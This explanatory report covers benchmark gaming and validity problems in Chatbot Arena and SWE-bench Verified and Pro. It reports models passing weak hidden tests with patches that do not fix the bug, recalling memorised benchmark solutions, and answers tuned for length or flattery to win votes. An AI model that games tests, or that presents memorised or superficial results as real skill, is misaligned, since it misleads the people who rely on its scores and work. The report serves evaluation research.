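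Another way is to see how little practice the weaker model needs to catch up. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used a method that supplies almost no correct answers. The model practises on a single solved problem, then answers each test question many times and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. This can teach it the format and make it more consistent, but it can hardly teach it new mathematics. When Wang and Heckel split the questions in half and tested models on the half they had not practised on, the scores were almost the same.

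They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions originally led it by an average of 27 points. After all the models went through the procedure, that lead nearly disappeared, which suggests that the original model already had most of the ability. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, however, kept its advantage. Its developers had trained it on the output of a stronger model, and Wang and Heckel think this taught it to reason in ways that the others had not learned.

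Their work also shows a weakness in the earlier correction. When they instead fine-tuned one model on 1,000 worked solutions, its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset the solutions came from. Anyone who equalises preparation by fine-tuning therefore has to choose the fine-tuning data carefully, because the choice could accidentally favour some models.

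Training can produce a real gain in one skill while weakening another, so researchers also need to test skills that developers did not train for. When Hugging Face introduced its new tests in 2024, the chat version of Llama 3 70B came second overall. But it scored only 4.9 on GPQA, where guessing scores 0, while the base model Meta built it from scored 19.7. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive fine-tuning had made the model lose some of its expert knowledge.

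## Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 release

Chatbot Arena, which Hugging Face recommended when it closed its own leaderboard, has no fixed test questions for a developer to leak or memorise. Visitors write their own questions and vote between pairs of anonymous answers, and these votes determine the ranking. Developers could still optimise for the score by learning what voters like and by trying many versions of a model before choosing one. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena score for a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that the public could not download. The version it released ranked far lower.

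### From votes to a score

Researchers, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the Chatbot Arena website in April 2023. A visitor types any request and receives answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor picks the better answer, calls it a tie or marks both as bad, and then learns the models' names. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, and that 77% of the conversations were in English.

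Counting wins would not be enough to rank the models, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would win more often. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single score. If models A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a voter prefers A is:

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Chiang and colleagues write the same formula in different units. The 400 comes from the Elo system for rating chess players, which Arena used at first. Many people still call an Arena score an Elo score. Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 10 points raises the higher-scoring model's chance to 51%, 100 points to 64% and 400 points to 91%.

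A program then finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 64% of its battles with B, and B wins 64% of its battles with C. The best-fitting scores put A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if the two were never paired. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models without testing every possible pair.

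The program gives more weight to votes on pairs that the site showed less often, so appearing more often does not by itself raise a model's score. Each score has a confidence interval. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place.

An Arena score describes only how a model compares with others on the site, so adding 50 points to every score would not change any of the predicted results. This means the ranking can stay the same when people's expectations rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes marking both answers as bad rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. But among voters who picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no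 trend in 2024.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, a large improvement by the voters' standards. Voters did not know which answer came from the newer model, so the reputation of new models cannot explain the gain.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Researchers then found a note in Meta's documentation that the Arena version, which was not the one people could download, had been "optimized for conversationality".

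Within days, Arena's operator, then called LMArena, wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. That version ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

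A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one also did well on Arena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a rumour that Meta had trained the models on test sets. He attributed mixed reports about the models' quality to services that were still setting them up. Meta acknowledged that the two ranks belonged to different versions, which explains the difference without the rumour.

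Meta broke no explicit Arena rule and disclosed that the version was experimental. But some readers used the rank to judge the model they could download. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that second place had "really impressed" him and that he regretted not reading the small print. He called the score "completely worthless to me" because he could not use the model that had earned it. A company that chooses models to try from the top of a ranking could have made the same mistake.

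The experimental version's score of 1417 may have been fair, since voters did choose its answers. The released version's 32nd place is an incomplete measure of its quality. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index, and its *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released version 15th of 101 models at the time of its release. The Decoder noted that many models on Arena had nearly equal scores, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

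### Choosing the best of many variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, reported that Meta had tested at least 27 variants on Arena before the release. The paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference later that year, analysed records of about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025. To find unreleased models, the researchers also collected battles from the site between January and March 2025. They found 10 variants from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic labs. Meta's total rises to 43 if Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks is included.

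Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, led the study and employed several of the researchers. The paper discloses that some of its authors had submitted models. The researchers began investigating after noticing that the site showed one of these models less often than models from larger companies. These ties gave them a reason to look for unfairness, while LMArena had reasons to defend the ranking.

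A developer could submit several unreleased models to Arena under anonymous labels and release the one that scored highest. Arena published a score only for the released model, so the public could not see how the others had done.

Some of the advantage is luck. Suppose all the variants are equally good and each score has a standard error (typical random error) of 10 points. On average, the highest of 10 scores will be about 15 points too high, and the highest of 27 about 20. This is regressional Goodhart, and it would happen even if the developer didn't know the variants were identical.

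A standard error of ten points is realistic for a Chatbot Arena score. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The two scores had confidence intervals of roughly ±21 points, which correspond to a standard error of just over 10.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals overlap and the gap is ordinary noise. The response gives the lower score as 1054. LMArena is correct, and the experiment does not reveal a fault in the voting. But a developer who can test twice and keep the better result benefits from ordinary noise.

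Votes cast after the release gradually reduce the effect of luck on the score, because they played no part in the selection. If the chosen variant's score starts 20 points too high, its average error will fall to 10 points once the variant has as many new votes as old ones, and to 2 points once it has nine times as many.

A real difference in what voters like does not fade. Suppose the variants' true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points, while the standard error is still 10. The best of 27 will then score about 45 points above the average variant. About 36 of those points will remain however many people vote:

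| Variants tested | Luck, if all are identical | Lasting gain, if they differ | Luck, if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 28 | 7 |
| 27 | 20 | 36 | 9 |
| 50 | 22 | 40 | 10 |

Cohere's larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, probably shows both effects. Singh and colleagues submitted two variants that had performed about equally well in Cohere's own tests. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The gap is about twice its standard error, so luck alone probably doesn't explain it.

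The researchers also simulated the whole practice, and an early version of the paper put the gain at about 100 points for ten variants. LMArena objected that the plot used bell curves of arbitrary width and was unrelated to Arena's data. In the revised simulation, which generates votes and fits scores to them, the gain is about 50 points for 20 variants. A gain of that size would raise a 50% win rate to 57%, but it still depends on how much the simulated variants differ.

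LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. That estimate is plausible for the part of the gain due to luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high, or somewhat less if some votes were ties. The simulation gives a larger gain partly because its variants really differ.

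LMArena did not deny that choosing between variants can raise a score, but it argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This defence is reasonable if voters prefer more useful answers, but much weaker if they prefer answers that only look better. It hardly applies to Meta, which advertised the variant that voters liked and released a different one.

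The two sides also disagreed about who could use the procedure. Singh and colleagues described it as an undisclosed practice that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. LMArena had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, more than for xAI or OpenAI. At least four of these were part of the researchers' experiments, and they write that Cohere had never submitted a variant before. Even if the option was open to everyone, it may have mainly helped large companies, which have more variants to test.

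Some developers were clearly competing for first place. A Google model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model overtook it on 20 November, and a different Google model took the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that a new model cannot be built in a week, so Google must have been testing several at once. That is likely, although a company may also have several versions ready for ordinary reasons.

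In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) thought LMArena's first replies had missed the main problem. Publishing a score only for the released model does not stop a developer from using the variants' scores to decide which one to release. He wanted a footnote on each top score giving the number of variants the developer had tested and the others' scores. Readers could then estimate how much of a lead was luck and see whether the whole model family was strong or only one unusual variant.

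### What voters reward

The battles that LMArena published in April 2025 give some idea of why the experimental Maverick was popular. The Decoder reports that the model's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* expresses bafflement that voters kept choosing answers that were wordy and often wrong, though this is one reader's impression of the battles, without a count of the errors. Willison also observes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better on Arena.

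Voters may also have liked an agreeable tone. Meta's phrase "optimized for conversationality" suggests that the company was aiming for one. The published accounts do not separate the effect of tone from the effects of length and layout. But voters who don't know the answer to their own question can more easily judge whether a reply seems friendly and thorough than whether it is true.

Arena tries to remove some of these effects with a method called style control. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form, with x measuring a feature such as length, the probability that a voter prefers A becomes:

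1 / (1 + 10^((b − a − k(x_A − x_B))/400))

The program estimates k and the scores together from the votes. Suppose that, between models of equal quality, an answer that is 200 words longer wins 55% of the time. The program will then treat those 200 words as worth about 35 points and exclude those points from the score of a model that always writes that much more.

With style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth place. This suggests that length and formatting explain part of its success. They probably do not explain all of it, since the released version ranked 32nd, although the two drops are hard to compare because many models had similar scores. Meta may also have improved the experimental version in ways that users would value, or given it a tone that style control did not measure.

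The correction is also imperfect in principle. A longer answer may be better because it explains more, so deducting points for length can remove real quality. The correction also covers only the features that Arena measures, so a developer that gains less from bulleted lists has more reason to work on other qualities that please voters, such as confidence or flattery.

By August 2025 style control was the default for ordinary chat, but the *Leaderboard Changelog* records that Arena switched it off for models that search the web, because style affected votes on those models differently.

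In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and it found two other biases in the votes. The answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Neither advantage is related to the quality of the new answer, so Arena added both to the formula before it counted the votes.

Arena scores also depend on what voters ask about. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may overfit their models to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site. Singh and colleagues note that its users lean towards software developers. One set of 33,000 published conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so voters could not test a model on a long document, and a high score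 could not rule out weakness there. On one outside test with texts of about 120,000 tokens, or word fragments, the released Maverick answered 28% of questions correctly, compared with 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had already become suspicious of the ranking from using the models himself. According to The Decoder's report on the study, a Gemini model led Arena by a wide margin but disappointed him, while Claude 3.5, which he thought was among the best for everyday work, ranked much lower. He also saw small models with little knowledge of the world near the top. His experience doesn't show that voters were wrong, because he may have wanted different things from a model. He suggested OpenRouter's usage ranking as an alternative, but developers can influence that too.

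### Learning from the voters' questions

A developer that connects its own model to Arena sees every request that voters send to that model, so the site is a source of training data as well as a test. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Developers whose models ran on other companies' servers could request only 20% of the data from their own battles.

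Much of the difference came from how often the site showed each model. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the small company Reka never exceeded 3.3%. LMArena answered that it showed the best models more often, whoever had built them, to improve visitors' experience. Because the votes are weighted, appearing more often does not directly raise a model's score, but its developer still receives more data.

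Past requests are useful because many recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Arena therefore has a mild form of the problem it was meant to avoid, even though nobody publishes a fixed list of questions.

To see how much such data could help, the researchers fine-tuned a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters three times, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They tested the results on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU:

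| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%. The MMLU score fell slightly, but this is weak evidence of harm, since the model with the most Arena data scored higher on MMLU than the one with 30%.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the experiment could not support a claim about gains on Arena itself. The published abstract now states that the 112% gain was on ArenaHard. The researchers had chosen the test because its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation need not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of request, as causal Goodhart predicts. The experiment shows that Arena data can greatly improve results on a closely related test, but not how many more human votes the model would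 have won.

The gain may still be useful, since someone who wants help with the kinds of requests Arena users write might well prefer the model trained on Arena data. This is training on the test task, and its advantage depends on how closely a buyer's own work resembles what people ask on the site. LMArena also limits how much repeated requests can affect the scores by discarding most copies of the most frequent ones. The filter, which it strengthened in July 2025, removes about 10% of votes.

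Singh and colleagues also pointed out that a model that leaves the site keeps a score that partly reflects what people used to ask. Of the 243 models they tracked, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the other three. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that one model's chance of beating another stays constant. If B beat the retired model D on the old tasks but would have lost to it on the new ones, the old wins still raise B's score. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how much it has distorted the real ranking. Singh and colleagues also found that the site had retired a modestly larger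 share of models with downloadable weights (about 88%) than of proprietary ones (80%).

### New rules and a commercial operator

LMArena changed its rules after both disputes. It first promised that, if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Since September 2025 it has instead marked the score of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. This deals with the part of the selection effect that comes from luck, or at least warns readers about it.

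Arena's current rules, published in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, date from 30 April 2026 and also address what happened with Llama 4. A developer can get a public score for a model before its release, but must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until voters have evaluated the released version.

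Developers may still test multiple variants, and the rules do not require them to disclose how many, as Willison had wanted them to do in a footnote. Arena also gives developers conversation data from these tests to help improve their models. At least 20% of battles must be between publicly available models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one. A company that tests many variants can still learn more about voters than one that tests a single variant.

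Arena began as a university research project and became a company with Andreessen Horowitz as a founding investor. It shortened its name from LMArena in early 2026. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a summary written for investors, reports that the AI companies on the public leaderboard also pay Arena for private evaluations. It describes this as a threat to public trust but does not report that any payment affected a rank. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of the calculation, but not the scores of variants that developers never released.

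Arena has also begun to rely less on votes. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks, such as using a computer's command line, partly by what happens during the work. The changelog shows that good measures were hard to find. One score, for "steerability", originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and a model that made none earned nothing. Another score measured how quickly a model recovered from failed commands and gave no credit for avoiding failures. Arena replaced both measures in the autumn of 2026, and many models' positions on the command-line ranking changed even though the models themselves were the same.

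## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Programming seems easier to score than conversation, because an evaluator can run the code and see whether it works. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair jobs from public software projects, became the usual measure of AI coding after its release in August 2024. OpenAI had helped create it, but dropped it in February 2026 and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation within five months. Scores on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI judged about 30% of those tasks to be broken. Models did become better at programming, but they had also been trained on some of the public code, and developers had begun training them on tasks built to resemble the benchmark.

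### From a bug report to a test task

Programmers store a project's code in a repository, often on the website GitHub. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in a post called an issue. A programmer with a solution submits a set of changes to the code, called a patch, in a pull request. The project's maintainers then merge the patch into the code or ask for revisions. Pull requests often include unit tests, short programs that check whether one part of the software behaves correctly.

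Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023, with 2,294 tasks from 12 repositories of Python code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how an issue becomes a task:

1. The evaluator takes an issue that a pull request has already resolved and restores the code to its state before the fix.
2. The model receives the text of the issue and the code. It can edit the files, but it does not see the tests.
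3. The evaluator applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. Those in one group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the model has resolved the issue. Those in the other group passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else.
4. The model solves the task only if every test in both groups passes. Its score is the share of tasks it solves.

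The model works through a scaffold, the software that lets it search files, run commands and see the results. A score depends on both the model and the scaffold. On an easier subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one.

The hidden tests are also poorly suited to grading other solutions, because programmers wrote them to check one particular fix. In one task, a user of the machine learning library scikit-learn complained that the software ignored a setting called "copy". The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, and their test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words they agreed on while discussing the pull request. A model that sees only the complaint is very unlikely to produce those words.

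### How Verified became the standard

OpenAI used SWE-bench in its safety work to judge how well its models could act on their own, but unfair tasks made the models look less capable than they were. So OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

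GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench tasks and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Some of the increase came from easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks. Most of the remaining tasks were small. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced programmer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

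Verified scores soon became a routine part of model launches. Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that they also appeared in sales presentations, executive briefings and companies' plans for adopting AI tools. But developers sometimes tested their models on different subsets of the tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Evaluators commonly leave out tasks that do not run reliably on their computers.

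A model that solves 357 tasks scores 74.8% if its developer counts only the 477 tasks it ran, but 71.4% if the developer counts all 500 and treats the other 23 as failures. The real effect is probably much smaller, because models can solve many of the omitted tasks. Epoch AI also omits 16 tasks and calculated that this would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points. Still, a gap of a point or two between the scores developers announce could partly reflect which tasks they ran.

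### The audit of Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported.

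The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a detail that the issue did not mention. One task came from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests look for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features or fixes. A pull request for SymPy, a library for algebra, had fixed three bugs. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.
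- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. A model that scored 80.9% would have solved about 404 of the 418 remaining tasks, which leaves little room for improvement.

The limit is not exact, because a faulty task is not always impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If the model that scored 80.9% had passed 31 of the faulty tasks, it would have solved only 373 of the 418 others, or 89%, and a model that was better at programming could still have scored higher. Those 31 tasks would also have added about six points to its score, roughly equal to the gain of the previous half-year. The best score was therefore a poor guide to how much progress developers had made and how much was left.

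OpenAI audited tasks that its model tended to fail. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct patches, but it is likely to miss tests that accept incorrect ones. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### SWE-Bench Pro and its rapid rise

OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI, which had built the GSM1k arithmetic test, released it in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, with several changes meant to fix known problems in Verified.

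The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines, while the average human solution in Pro changes 107 lines across four files. For Pro, people also wrote out the requirements for each task and the names that the tests expect, so that fewer correct patches would fail on an unstated detail. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with this extra information and 8.4% with the problem description alone.

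To limit contamination, Scale AI took the 731 public tasks from code with copyleft licences. These licences generally require anyone who distributes software based on the code to share their own code on the same terms, which may discourage AI companies from training on copyleft code. Scale AI also bought private code from startups for 276 commercial tasks and kept another 858 tasks secret to check for overfitting later.

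The starting score of 23.3% equals the paper's result for GPT-5 at medium effort, with at most 50 steps and $2 of spending per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limits but 41.8% in the paper's main results, which list no spending limit. If the later scores also came from runs without a tight budget, about 16 of the 57 points gained in eight months might have come from looser limits rather than better models.

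### The audit of Pro

In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and searched the code for information that might make each task fair, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks.

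Many of the faults were the same as in Verified. Tests required unstated details, task descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and some descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. The auditors also found "low-coverage" tests, which make a task too easy because they check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch can pass.

This is why "about 30% broken" does not mean that 70% is the highest possible score. The best model had already scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so it must have passed many of the broken ones:

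| | Review with AI agents | Review by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Score for solving only the sound tasks | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks the best model must have passed | at least 56 | at least 105 |
| Tasks mainly broken by low-coverage tests | about 30 | about 69 |

Low-coverage tests explain only some of these passes. On either count, the best model also passed at least a couple of dozen tasks that were broken in other ways. It may have guessed the unstated requirement from the style of the surrounding code or memorized the human solution. Some of the tasks may also have been unfair but still solvable.

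By the engineers' count, the best model could have solved from 70% to 100% of the sound tasks, depending on how many broken ones it passed. OpenAI concluded: "we retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro."

### What the models had already seen

The fixes to public bugs are also public, so if a model's training data includes code from GitHub, it may include the solution to a task. OpenAI warned about this when it released SWE-bench Verified.

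For the first audit, OpenAI tested whether three models had memorized benchmark tasks: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the solution, and had it question the three models over 15 rounds. Another AI model judged how much of the task they could recall. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's description and fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Because GPT-5 could have given away the answers in its questions, OpenAI had a second AI judge check the strongest cases.

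OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It has good evidence that all three models had seen some tasks, but it did not publish an estimate of how many points this added to their scores. Its conclusion about the gains is therefore plausible but unproven.

Memorised answers can also be hard to separate from useful knowledge. One task in Django, a framework for building websites, requires a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1, and inferred that hidden tests would check for it. Knowing Django's history would help someone who works on Django, but not a company whose code has never been public.

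Claude Opus 4.1 solved 17.8% of Pro's commercial tasks and 22.7% of its public tasks, even with the $2 limit on the public ones. GPT-5 at high effort solved 15.7% and 25.9%, respectively. This is only a rough comparison. Exposure to the public code could explain the gap, but Deng and colleagues attribute it to harder code at the startups. OpenAI also found some contamination in Pro's public tasks, but it was rarer than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory.

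OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged the problem in notes but still advertised their scores. Ganhotra reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk beside the Pro score with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, it said in a footnote that its checks had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench.

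### Training sets built like the benchmark

A developer can also raise the score deliberately by training on the test task, and open-source researchers have documented how they did this for SWE-bench.

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 2,438 practice tasks built "in close alignment with SWE-Bench". The researchers used the benchmark's own programs to turn pull requests into tasks and to check the tests. They excluded all 12 of its repositories to avoid contamination. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 491 successful attempts. The Qwen model's Verified score rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Such training partly teaches good working habits. The untrained models often got stuck repeating one action, and training usually reduced this.

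Real pull requests are slow to turn into tasks because someone has to get each old version of the software running. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with working software, introduces bugs that make its tests fail, and has a language model write an issue describing each problem. This produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,016 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its score on Verified from about 7% to 40.2%. Four of SWE-bench's creators also worked on SWE-smith.

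SWE-smith also tests the effect of focusing training on one of the benchmark's own repositories. It trains the model on another 700 successful attempts at fixing artificial bugs in SymPy, using a version of the code from before the test issues appeared. The model's score on 22 SymPy tasks from Verified rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, even though it had not seen the answers, while its general performance fell slightly. A developer who did the same for all 12 repositories could raise its Verified score considerably, but a customer with other code would gain little.

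Broader practice can build a skill that people want. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that reinforcement learning on such tasks teaches models to explore code and plan their work as well as to write functions. Results on Pro give this some support, because part of the SWE-smith advantage carried over to new and harder tasks. With the same scaffold, the SWE-smith model led GPT-4o by 40.2% to 23.0% on Verified. On Pro, a SWE-smith model of the same size led by only 6.8% to 4.9%. The comparison is demanding because Pro also includes JavaScript, TypeScript and Go, while all the SWE-smith tasks were in Python.

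Other groups soon built similar training sets. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes training on successful attempts at 2,048 tasks, again from repositories outside SWE-bench. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) argues that because these sets rely mostly on existing GitHub repositories, they make it hard to teach a model the full range of programming skills. Some researchers kept targeting SWE-bench after its faults were known. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), which describes a system for training coding models, appeared in the month OpenAI abandoned Verified. It chose Verified as more reliable than the full benchmark.

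This is direct evidence that researchers moved effort towards the form of the benchmark. It does not show how much of the leading companies' progress came from the same method, because the open projects trained smaller models that started from much lower scores.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

To find out whether models had become better programmers, researchers need a judgement that does not depend on the hidden tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four software maintainers, from three of Verified's 12 repositories, to review 296 patches by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, as well as 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

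Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore treated a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

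Some patches had poor style or did not follow the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not fix the bug, even though they passed every test. METR does not treat this as a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt each, while a human programmer normally revises a patch after the maintainers comment on it. Better instructions might also have solved many of the style problems.

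The models' adjusted scores with maintainers still improved over time, so part of the progress on Verified was real. METR estimated that these scores rose by about 10 points a year less than the test scores, but called this evidence weak. Among models that were the best at their release, the difference was about 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

Verified's tests also missed some real progress because they do not measure code quality, such as how tidy the code is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly by writing better code, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

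As another check, the company Specific Labs tested models in September 2026 on ten tasks from the private software of real companies. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first, with 38.8% of attempts successful. That is far below the best score on Pro's public tasks, but the tasks differ in difficulty as well as in secrecy, and ten are too few to rank closely matched models. To measure how fast models have improved, someone would have to run old and new models on the same private tasks.

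### OpenAI's two roles and a proposed audit trail

OpenAI organised the work on Verified, advertised its models with the scores and later declared the benchmark unsuitable, all while competing with the other companies on the list. METR notes that Anthropic's models held the top score on Verified for most of its history. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro on 8 July 2026, in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

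Neither fact shows that the audits were wrong. OpenAI published examples that outsiders can compare with the original code, and it reported contamination in its own model. But the company decided when to audit each benchmark and which tasks to examine. In a blog post, Reiter (2025) had already accused companies such as OpenAI of adjusting benchmarks and leaderboard rules to improve their own scores.

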